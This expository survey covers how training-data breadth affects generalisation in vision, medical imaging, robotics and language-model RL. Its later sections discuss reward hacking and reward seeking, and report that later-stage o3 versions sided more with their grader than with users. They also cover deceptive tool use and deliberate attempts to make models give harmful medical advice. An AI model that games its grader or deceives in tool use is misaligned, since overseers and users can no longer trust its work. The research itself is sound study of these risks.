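Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization*, varied the number of training domains while keeping the total number of images roughly constant. They used four standard image collections with four domains each, testing on one domain and training on either the other three or each possible pair of those three. Average accuracy fell from 66.5 percent with three training domains to 57.4 percent with two. The drop was largest on PACS, from 83.5 to 71.3 percent, and smallest, at 6.4 points, on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations.

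The networks in this experiment were trained with Zhang and Chen's method, AdaODM, rather than plain ERM. AdaODM gives each source domain its own classifier and trains the shared features to make the classifiers agree. In their main comparison, this training alone scored 69.0 percent against 69.1 for ERM, so the domain-count result probably carries over to ordinary training. AdaODM then adjusts the network while it processes the test images. In the domain-count experiment, this step added about half a point, compared with nine points from adding the third domain.

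Nine points may overstate the effect. With only two domains, the method has too few classifiers to compare, so Zhang and Chen gave each domain two, which may have hurt performance. A separate experiment with a single source domain averages 55.4 percent over the same four collections. Together, these figures would mean that the second domain added 2 points and the third added 9, whereas returns usually diminish. The comparison is rough because the single-domain experiment didn't match the number of images, but it is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

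In an older experiment that followed the curve much further, Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018, *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*) trained networks to recognise spoken commands and treated each speaker as a domain. Their explicit robustness method, CrossGrad, trains one network to predict the word and another to predict the speaker. It alters each recording slightly in the direction that most increases the speaker network's error, then trains the word network on both the original and the altered recording, with the same word label. In effect, this adds speakers who sound a little different from the real ones.

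| Training speakers | Ordinary training | Change with CrossGrad | Change with DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.2% | +2.3 | +0.4 |
| 100 | 72.6% | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| 200 | 79.1% | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | −0.4 | −3.3 |

CrossGrad, which simulates new speakers, helps less as real speakers are added to the training data. At a thousand speakers it does slightly worse than ordinary training, though the difference is not statistically significant. Under ordinary training, error is roughly proportional to the number of speakers raised to the power −0.36. At that rate, going from 40 speakers to about 48 would have given the same 2.3-point improvement as CrossGrad did at its best, and recruiting eight more volunteers usually costs less than developing a new training method.

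Shankar and colleagues don't mention holding the number of recordings constant, so the curve combines the effects of more speakers and more recordings. That combined effect is still the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to collect more data or adopt a special method. The setting also suits broad data unusually well. The test speakers come from the same collection as the training speakers and say the same twelve commands, so they are close to new draws from the same population of domains, as the theory assumes.

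### Diverse scans for MRI reconstruction

In medical imaging, the variety in the data often comes from the scanners. An MRI scan takes less time if the scanner records only a quarter of the usual measurements and a neural network reconstructs the image from them. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) tested whether such a network handles an unfamiliar kind of scan better after training on many other kinds or on the best single kind. To find the best single kind, they trained a separate network on each and chose the one that did best on the unfamiliar scans. A developer without any of those scans could not make this choice, so Lin and Heckel were comparing diverse training with a stronger baseline than such a developer would have.

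Diverse training helped in all three shifts that Lin and Heckel tested in detail: from knees to brains, from three types of image contrast to a fourth, and from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnet to scanners with a 3-tesla magnet. Each source supplied 2,048 images, so the diverse set was five to seven times as large as the single-source set, and some of the gain may have come from the extra data. Lin and Heckel partly address this by measuring effective robustness. They plot many networks, including some trained on a quarter of the data, and the networks trained on diverse data lie above the line that the others follow. More images of the same kind would be expected to move a network along that line rather than off it.

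Lin and Heckel then pooled 13 datasets, totaling 413,000 image slices, and tested on four others. For each of three network designs, training on the pooled data gave clearly better reconstructions on the unfamiliar sets than training on fastMRI, the largest public source, and didn't reduce quality on fastMRI itself. They also trained networks directly on the four test sources to see how much improvement was still possible, and the pooled network often fell short of these.

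The pooled network came closest on side-view brain slices from the CC-359 collection. But the training data already contained top-view and front-view slices from CC-359, so the test changed the viewing direction but not the make of scanner, and probably not the patients. Another of the four test sets came from the same weak-magnet scanner project as one of the training sets. These are mild cases of domain contamination, and they make the pooled network look more ready for a new hospital than it may be.

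Lin and Heckel's explanation fits this reading. For each test image, they used features from the vision model CLIP to find the most similar training image, and found that average similarity closely tracks reconstruction quality. A diverse collection is more likely to contain images close to the target. Adding data therefore helps by improving training coverage, and stops helping when the new images are no closer to the target than those already in the collection.

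Networks trained on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities reconstructed tumours and other abnormalities about as well as networks that had also seen 2,500 images containing them, so this extra coverage was unnecessary. Long training, however, could undo part of the robustness. In one experiment, quality on unfamiliar scans began to fall after about 15 passes through the data, while quality on familiar scans was still rising slowly. Stopping early gives up almost no quality on familiar scans, but a developer who tests only on those scans would see no reason to do it.

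### Power laws for robots

The most detailed curves come from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), for which a Tsinghua University-based team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. People performed a task with a hand-held gripper, and a neural network learned to imitate them. Each domain pairs a place, with its own lighting, background and clutter, with an object that appears nowhere else. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

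The team gathered about 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 such pairs and trained networks on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs. It tested every network in eight new places with two new objects in each. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task without knowing which network controlled the arm, and the team rescaled the total so that a perfect score is 1.

Let the gap be the distance from a perfect score, and let $N$ be the number of training pairs. The team found that the gap roughly follows a power law:

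$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how many more domains a developer needs to shrink the gap. Halving it requires multiplying $N$ by $2^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many domains, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. A fit to the team's scores gives an exponent of about 0.68 for the mouse task and 0.58 for pouring, so each halving takes about 2.8 times as many pairs for the mouse task and 3.3 times as many for pouring.

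For the mouse task, $\beta$ is about 1.26. Setting the gap to 0.01 and solving for $N$ gives roughly 1,200 pairs, close to the team's own figure of 1,191 for a score of 0.99. The team did not test this prediction, which requires 37 times as many pairs as the largest training set. The six data points behind it also follow a steepening curve. Going from one pair to two closed 2 percent of the gap, while going from 16 to 32 closed 62 percent. If the curve keeps steepening, far fewer than 1,191 pairs would be enough. If the robot has some failures that more variety cannot fix, such as a slipping gripper, no number of pairs will be enough. The team considered adding a floor for such failures to the formula but decided that six points were too few to estimate it.

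The evidence that variety matters more than quantity is stronger than the evidence for the exact law. The team also trained on fractions of the demonstrations, so its scores can be compared at the same total number of demonstrations, which is about 900 in each row below.

| Training pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 110 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | about 55 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
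| 32 | about 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With 32 pairs, quadrupling the number of demonstrations raised the scores only to 0.88 and 0.92. In another experiment, with 16 places and four objects in each, performance stopped improving at around 800 demonstrations, although the team tested up to 6,400. It levelled off because the eightieth demonstration at one table adds little to the first fifty. Extra objects in the same place also stopped helping once there were about 16 places. The team therefore recommends many places, one object in each and about 50 demonstrations per pair. Following this recipe, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The robot then succeeded in 87.5 and 90 percent of attempts in new places.

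The averages hide poor results at some sites. Pouring succeeded in 85 percent of attempts overall, but in only two of five at one of the eight test sites. That result matters to a buyer who needs the robot to work in one particular kitchen, and eight sites are too few to estimate how many kitchens would have success rates that low.

Thirty-two places were enough to teach the robot a task partly because the visual part of its network starts from DINOv2, a vision model already trained on a very large and far more varied collection of images. When the team trained the same architecture from scratch on the pouring data, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03. The project didn't test any explicit robustness method, so we don't know whether one would have reduced the number of places further.

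### Targets between the training domains and beyond them

Training on the same number of domains can give very different results, depending on where the new domain lies. In a version of the digit task without colour, Shankar and colleagues made six domains by turning digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, then trained on five angles and tested on the sixth. CrossGrad scored between 97.7 and 98.6 percent on the four middle angles, but only 88.3 percent at 0 degrees and 91.4 percent at 75. The other methods they list also did worse at these two angles.

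CrossGrad alters training images, which can fill gaps between the training angles, but Shankar and colleagues point out that the alterations don't go beyond the range of those angles. Digits at 30 degrees fall within that range, between training digits at 15 and 45 degrees, while digits at 75 degrees have training neighbours on one side only. On digits at both ends, CrossGrad did slightly worse than a simpler method that alters images without using the domains.

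Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, trace the weakness to most methods' assumption that the domains form an unordered set. If the domains come in a sequence, a model can also learn how each one changes into the next. Their method trains a network so that class averages computed from one domain correctly classify images from the next, for example from images rotated 30 degrees to images rotated 45. At test time, it applies the same step to the last training domain to classify images from the unseen domain that follows. They prove that the error in that unseen domain is bounded by the sum of the error on the predicted version of the domain, a term for how badly the learned step reproduced the earlier steps, and a term for how irregular the steps are.

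This explicit method can handle a trend that continues past the training data, which extra breadth may not do. If a hospital's patients get older every year, next year's patients will be older on average than those from any year in the training data, and adding films from ten years ago only adds younger patients. The method works only if the order of the domains is known and the change is fairly steady. It would fail after an abrupt change, such as the purchase of a new scanner.

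Real domains also differ in many respects at once. A new hospital's patients may fall within the age range of the training hospitals while its MRI field strength falls outside their range. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether their finding about angles extends to such cases. Still, a developer choosing which hospital to add is likely to gain more from one that widens the range than from another in the middle of it.

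### When a second hospital does harm

Recognising the scanner can reveal the correct output in diagnosis, but not in MRI reconstruction, where the correct output is the image itself. Adding a hospital's data to the training set may therefore make a diagnostic classifier worse, even when it will be used at that hospital.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They used public chest X-ray collections from four hospitals and nine labels, eight for specific findings or their absence and one for any disease. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's X-rays and another on those plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on held-out X-rays from both hospitals and scored each network by its accuracy in the worst of four groups: ill and healthy patients at each hospital. The network trained on two hospitals scored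 lower in 47 of 108 settings, or 43 percent.

The test favoured the larger training set because the test included data from the second hospital. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined data down to the size of the single collection, the share of settings with a loss rose to 51 percent, so the extra films had hidden some of the harm from mixing. Zech and colleagues had earlier found that pooling two hospitals improved average accuracy on a test set drawn from both. Both findings can be true, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group of patients falls.

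The harm starts with a difference in how common the disease is. Suppose 10 percent of patients are ill at hospital A and 50 percent at hospital B, and suppose each scanner leaves a mark that identifies the hospital. If illness looks the same in the lungs at both, the odds of illness given the whole film split into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{ill} \mid \text{film})}{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{film})} = \log \frac{P(\text{lungs} \mid \text{ill})}{P(\text{lungs} \mid \text{healthy})} + \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

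Here $p$ is the share of ill patients at the hospital where the film was made. The last term is $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ at A and $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$ at B. The scanner's mark alone therefore shifts the log-odds by 2.2, which multiplies the odds of illness by nine.

Suppose a developer who has trained a network on films from B adds the films from A. The network trained on B alone classifies a patient as ill whenever the lungs' appearance is more likely in an ill patient than in a healthy one. A network trained on both that has learned the mark classifies a patient at A as ill only when that appearance is more than nine times as likely in an ill patient. If it is three times as likely, the pooled network puts the probability of illness at 75 percent when the film carries B's mark and 25 percent when it carries A's. It therefore misses ill patients at A whom the network trained on B alone would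 have caught. It will also miss such patients at any third hospital that has A's make of scanner but B's rate of illness.

Several of Compton and colleagues' results match this account. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital relative to the original one, the less favourable the change in worst-group accuracy. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, accuracy rose for patients the shortcut would label correctly and fell for those it would mislabel. The networks also had enough information to recognise the hospital. A simple linear classifier could use the internal features of any of the disease classifiers to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that the disease classifier had never trained on. An 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of a film was enough to tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6 percent accuracy.

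The shortcut probably explains only part of the damage. Pooling equal numbers of films from A and B makes 30 percent of the patients ill, down from 50 percent at B alone. Even a network that could not detect the scanner would then classify a patient as ill only if the evidence favoured illness by more than about 2.3 to one, and would miss more of the ill patients at both hospitals. Moving the cut-off for a diagnosis could correct this, but it would not remove a shortcut. The classifiers were also weak to begin with. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 16 percent. Adding a hospital rarely helped with pneumonia but almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which is easier to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on signs of the hospital when the disease itself is hard to detect.

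The obvious remedy is to balance the data, as Zech and colleagues did. Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients from the collection where the disease was rarer until the two disease rates matched. Balanced data gave better worst-group performance than unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 harmful settings, but it also beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the remaining harmful settings, leaving out the second hospital would have been better.

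Balancing can also make results worse where adding the second hospital had helped. It did so in 26 of 61 such settings, probably because it discards so much data. If hospital A has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them ill, matching hospital B's 50 percent rate means discarding 8,000 of the 9,000 healthy ones. Balancing helped most where the two hospitals' disease rates differed most. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set constant, the share of settings with a loss fell from 27 to 16 percent. They didn't test reweighting, which discards no images.

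Some failures have causes other than lost data. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can remain linked among images that look alike, especially when the hospital can't always be identified from the image. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Features from the networks for that label also identified the hospital less reliably, 93 percent of the time compared with 99 percent for the other networks.

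## More environments and broader safety training for language models

Photographs, scans and robot demonstrations all come with a correct output to copy. Developers train language models partly in another way, by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task several times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and each update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The tasks and their scoring procedure belong to an *environment*, which plays the role that a hospital plays for scans. Developers can produce hundreds or even thousands of environments, but in each one a model can learn things about the scoring that have little to do with the tasks.

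### What an environment contains

An environment consists of tasks, the rules for attempting them, any tools the model may use, and a check that produces the reward. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, define a text-only environment as

$$E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R)$$

where $I$ is a template for the prompt, $\mathcal{P}$ is a program that generates problems, and $R$ is a program that checks answers. In their sorting environment, $\mathcal{P}$ draws a list of numbers, the template turns it into a request to sort them, and $R$ compares the answer with the output of a sorting program. A difficulty setting controls the length of the list. The checker doesn't always need a solution of its own. For a Sudoku puzzle, it only has to confirm that the answer follows the rules.

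An agent is a model that acts through software tools, and it also needs an environment to act in. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance Seed, describes each environment as a database and a set of tools that read or change it. To book a flight, for example, an agent checks which seats are free, makes the booking and updates a calendar, and each action can change the data that later actions depend on.

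The sorting environment can generate unlimited lists, but one procedure sorts them all, so the millionth list adds very little, as does the eightieth robot demonstration at the same table. An environment that requires a different procedure, such as finding a route through a network, is a new domain.

Zeng and colleagues trace the idea to research on games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Procgen games. A program generates their levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The parallel is loose, because a new level of a familiar game is more like a new list in a sorting task than like a new environment.

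### From 1 environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, drawing problems from sources including programming contests, mathematics, optimisation, classic algorithms and logic puzzles. They set aside 50 environments at random for testing and chose 256 of the rest for training. They then trained four language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and all 256 training environments. Accuracy on the 50 held-out environments rose with the number of training environments for all four models.

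This is close to a fixed-budget design, because the training setup was the same for every set of environments. With 256 environments, each supplies only about 1/256 of the problems. The single environment had plenty of problems, and they got harder as the model improved. The gain therefore very probably comes from variety. The size of the gain is less certain, because there was only one fixed set for each number of environments, and the single-environment result depends on which environment was used.

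The held-out environments were new to the models, but they came from the same population as the training environments. The same team designed all 400 on the same principles. Each is a problem that a model works through in text, without running code, and that a program can check. A random split can also put similar problems, such as two route-finding problems, in both the training and held-out sets. These conditions are close to those under which learning theory guarantees that more domains help, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks of a different kind.

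Zeng and colleagues also tested on six public benchmarks of mathematics, code generation and logical reasoning, which are further from the training environments. They started from a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training it for about 1,100 more GPU hours on all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points. Training it for 3,600 more GPU hours on the old problems instead raised the score by 0.49 points. Much of this difference may come from the environments being new to the model rather than from their breadth, because the model had little left to learn from the old problems.

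A second comparison avoids this difficulty by starting from a model with no previous RL for reasoning. Training on the 400 environments beat training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 math problems, by about 2 points. This is decent evidence that the gains transfer beyond the suite, since the environments targeted none of the benchmarks. The gain is modest, though, and neither comparison varies the number of environments.

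Training on many environments also worked better when the procedure adjusted their difficulty. In *RLVE*, an environment's difficulty goes up a level whenever the model gets at least 90 percent of attempts right at the current hardest level. After 400 training steps, the highest levels ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. When Zeng and colleagues trained on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in each, the models consistently did worse, even though this range included every level reached with adjustment. When a problem is far too easy or far too hard, all attempts at it get the same score, and the model can't learn from comparing them. Adjusting the difficulty is meant to make learning efficient rather than to protect against shift, so it isn't explicit robustness training, but it goes beyond pooling data from many sources.

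### Two thousand environments for software agents

Writing environments by hand limits how many a team can make. *Agent-World* automated the work and produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Its themes came from tool documentation, industrial product documents, and descriptions of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software services. For each theme, one AI agent gathers data from the web and builds a database, and another writes tools for the database and tests for those tools. The pipeline keeps a tool only if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests.

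One of the two methods for making tasks starts from the solution. The pipeline links two tools when one needs the other's output, follows a random path along the links, and runs the resulting chain of tool calls to get the correct answer. A language model then writes a request that this chain would satisfy, without naming the tools.

The team reports that agents' average score on parts of three benchmarks, MCP-Mark, BFCL V4 and τ²-Bench, rises with the number of training environments. Because these benchmarks are separate from the training suite, they are a stronger test than a random split of one team's environments, but they still resemble the training data in form. For example, MCP-Mark tests agents on services that use the same protocol as many of the training themes. An agent that has learned to call such tools and read their error messages should do better on MCP-Mark even if its planning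 has not improved.

The content may also overlap, because a suite with about two thousand fine-grained categories is likely to include some of the services that benchmarks imitate. If a developer generated training environments from a benchmark's own instructions, the overlap would be even greater, and a high score would be almost no evidence of performance on unseen domains. A scaling curve is weaker evidence about breadth the more closely the training environments resemble the test.

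The final *Agent-World* agents benefited from targeted training as well as breadth. After a round of training, the system tests the agent on fresh tasks and generates new training tasks where it is weak. This shifts training towards the weakest domains, as min-max training does, but by adding new data instead of giving old data more weight. Scores also rose with the number of these rounds. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter agents outperformed other environment-scaling methods across 23 benchmarks, but part of that lead may come from the targeting.

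### Safety training in one domain and in twelve

Safety behaviour is what a model does when it could act dishonestly or harmfully. Developers can't train a model on every such situation, but they can reward good conduct in many different ones and hope that it carries over to the rest.

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk, and twelve domains, including health, law, education and engineering. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested a trait in one of the domains, and criteria for judging the reply. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, but the change requires new firmware and most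 of the robots are working. A good reply proposes the least risky workable plan and states the remaining risk.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models trained with equal compute. The first, the baseline, was trained on a standard RL mixture, and the second on the same mixture with 5 percent replaced by the new conversations. They tested both on 53 independently built evaluations of honesty, safety, health advice and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward check instead of doing the task. The second model did better on 44 of the evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

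Training on a single domain was enough for a broad improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model whose special 5 percent contained only health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where higher scores mean less cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on the new conversations from every domain except health and science improved on health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all twelve domains.

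Training therefore did not need to cover the test domain to improve results. It is still unclear whether twelve domains are better than one, because the 9.1-point and 11.3-point averages come from different sets of evaluations.

In a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the chosen traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did with the trait rewards. The developers had to specify good conduct and reward it, which counts against the idea that broad data alone can replace targeted safety training, at least when the data make up 5 percent of the mixture.

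The model also did better on a test of deceptive tool use, although the new conversations did not explicitly train good conduct during tool use. Its scores on that test were still low, at roughly 0.3 or less. A company that plans to give a model access to its systems needs reliable conduct on agent tasks, which is a much stronger result than improvement.

The training also helped against deliberate attempts to make models behave badly. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the multi-domain model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give harmful medical advice. This lowered a pre-RL model's score on a general misalignment test by 0.36 and the trait-trained model's by 0.08. They acknowledge that this second comparison can't separate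 the effect of training on the traits from the effect of a large amount of RL of any kind.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. GPT-OSS-20B improved in domains left out of its trait training, on alignment benchmarks, and under hostile prompts. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough for these two models, and that newer models have less room to improve. If they are right about quality, adding more domains with equally weak conversations would not help much.

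### What every environment has in common

Every RL environment includes a reward check, however much the tasks vary. A model can earn reward by learning each task, or it can develop a general habit of working out what the check rewards and producing that, which is called *reward seeking*. Unlike reward hacking, reward seeking is a pattern of reasoning, and during training it may produce exactly the work the developer wanted. It may cause problems later, when there is no grader or when the model's idea of what a grader would reward differs from what the user needs.

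A small calculation shows when a habit spreads. Suppose a share $p$ of responses show the habit and earn an average reward $r_1$, while the others earn $r_0$. If each update changes a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average, with step size $\eta$, then the share changes by

$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's average changes according to its covariance with reproductive success. With $\eta = 1$ and a reward gap of 0.1, the share of responses showing the habit grows by 0.1 percentage points per update when it is at 1 percent, and by 2.5 points when it is at 50 percent. The habit can spread without causing the higher reward, as long as the two are correlated.

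*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a constructed trait that is correlated with response quality but absent from the reward function. The equation closely tracked the trait's frequency through repeated updates. A trait that no response displayed did not change, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

The number of environments matters because learning carries over between them. The blog post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which a response either uses reward-seeking reasoning or relies on skill at the particular task. A trick for sorting lists is of little use for booking flights, but a habit of thinking about the grader might be useful in both. Suppose a developer spreads a fixed amount of training evenly over $N$ environments, and a fraction $c$ of what the model learns in one carries over to each of the others. If these effects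 simply add up, the effective practice in each environment, relative to training on that environment alone, is

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,c}{N}$$

The table uses the set sizes from *RLVE*, with $c = 0.05$ for task-specific skill and $c = 0.5$ for reward seeking. Both values of $c$ are invented for illustration.

| Environments | Practice, task-specific skill | Practice, reward seeking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
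| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9.3 |

The same arithmetic explains why broad training data helps. When a classifier is trained on data from many hospitals, a shortcut that works at only one hospital doesn't help the classifier on data from the others, while a sign of disease helps on data from all of them. Broad training therefore favours any feature that is useful across all the training environments, whether or not the developer wanted the model to use it.

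In *Physics of RL*, reward seeking prevails over task-specific reasoning once the number of environments passes a critical value. This value is higher when reward seeking is rarer before training, and the relation is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Simulations with environments that differed in similarity and starting skill gave the same qualitative result, under the assumption that reward seeking earns more on average than task-specific reasoning and transfers at least as well.

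Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and these measurements are meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing them.

Readers of *Physics of RL* questioned its assumptions. One pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so breadth might mainly strengthen honest general skills. The same reader argued that if reward seeking only adds a step to task skill, training would not favor that step. Another thought that motives tied to a particular context might lead a model to the best strategies faster. The post assumes that improving at one kind of reasoning has no effect on the other,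 and describes this assumption as unrealistic.

A lot therefore depends on whether a model that is already good at the task gets more reward by thinking about the grader. It probably gains little from this when the checker is exact, as in the sorting environment. It may gain more when another model judges replies against written criteria, since a reply can then score higher without being better.

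Adding a domain where the shortcut fails helped in the Colored MNIST experiments, but it does not easily solve this problem. A new environment can penalise a particular trick, but a model will still score well if it works out what the new check rewards. One reader suggested rewarding responses for staying on task as well as for their results. This might reduce reward seeking, or it might only teach models to stop writing down their reasoning about reward.

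Existing studies measure reward seeking but don't test how training breadth affects it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of RL. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and that users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in RL sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find this shift toward the grader. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether training breadth affected the results.

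Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced reward hacking, but the standard mixture made up at least 95 percent of training for both main models, so their result doesn't show what that mixture's variety contributed. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would first fine-tune a model until reward-seeking reasoning is common enough to study, and measure how much that reasoning helps in each environment. They would then run RL on smaller and larger sets of environments. If the prediction is right, reward seeking should take over in the larger sets even when fine-tuning had made it only slightly more common.

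## What web-scale training data covers and what lies outside it

Training images from the web can overlap with benchmarks, as large suites of agent environments can. For images, researchers have measured how much of a model's apparent generalisation comes from this overlap. Most of this work is about CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP learns, and why it seemed to generalise

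CLIP learns from images paired with text from the web. The original version used 400 million pairs. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a second network does the same for each text. In every training step, the networks receive $N$ pairs and learn to match each image with its own text. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and its text, both scaled to length 1, the loss for image $i$ is

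$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The loss is small when the image's embedding lies much closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in closeness affects the loss. A second term compares each text with the images in the same way.

To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible class, and CLIP picks the class whose phrase has the embedding closest to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

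OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement compares the model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both models classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the same objects, CLIP scored 88.9 percent and ResNet-101 scored 37.7. On sketches, the scores were 60.2 and 25.2 percent. General ability can't explain these differences, since the two models were equally accurate on photographs.

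Researchers built the sketch and art tests for networks trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches were an unseen domain for those networks. Many researchers still treated the tests as unseen domains for CLIP, although the 400 million web images it was trained on almost certainly include many drawings.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and reported that it closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. But they also found that CLIP scored only 88 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that very simple classifiers label more accurately, and that its training data contained almost nothing that looked like those digits.

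### Tracing the robustness to the data

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways, any of which could explain its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss (the matching loss above).

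To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on these captions and another on the usual class labels for the same images. Both sets fell on roughly the same line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on familiar data, so the captions had added no effective robustness. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet also gained little or none. Some prompts did raise effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect, because shift doesn't lower the accuracy of random guessing. Dataset size was already an unlikely cause of CLIP's robustness, since earlier work had found that dropping training images at random lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

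The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training distribution. Fang and colleagues took YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and trained a network on the images alone. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11 percent of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

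Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments are stronger evidence that the training distribution matters than that its diversity does, because they compared whole datasets that differ in many ways and did not vary diversity alone.

If the distribution is what matters, combining several web sources might give a model the strengths of each. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. Training on Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while training on Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places.

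Nguyen and colleagues then trained CLIP on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection gathered from web pages. The mixed model's effective robustness fell between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one level to the other. It still fell between the two when they trained on all 30 million images, so the result was not due to using fewer images from each source.

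They describe this as dilution, which is accurate for a developer who knows what shift to expect, but it may be less of a drawback for one who doesn't. Suppose one source gives 10 points of effective robustness on sketches and 2 on odd angles, and another gives the reverse. An even mix would give about 6 on both, which is worse than choosing the right source but better than choosing the wrong one.

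The result also seems to conflict with the gains from adding new domains in robotics and speech. The results probably differ because each web source already contains photographs, drawings and much else, so a second source changes the proportions more than it adds missing content.

### Training without drawings and paintings

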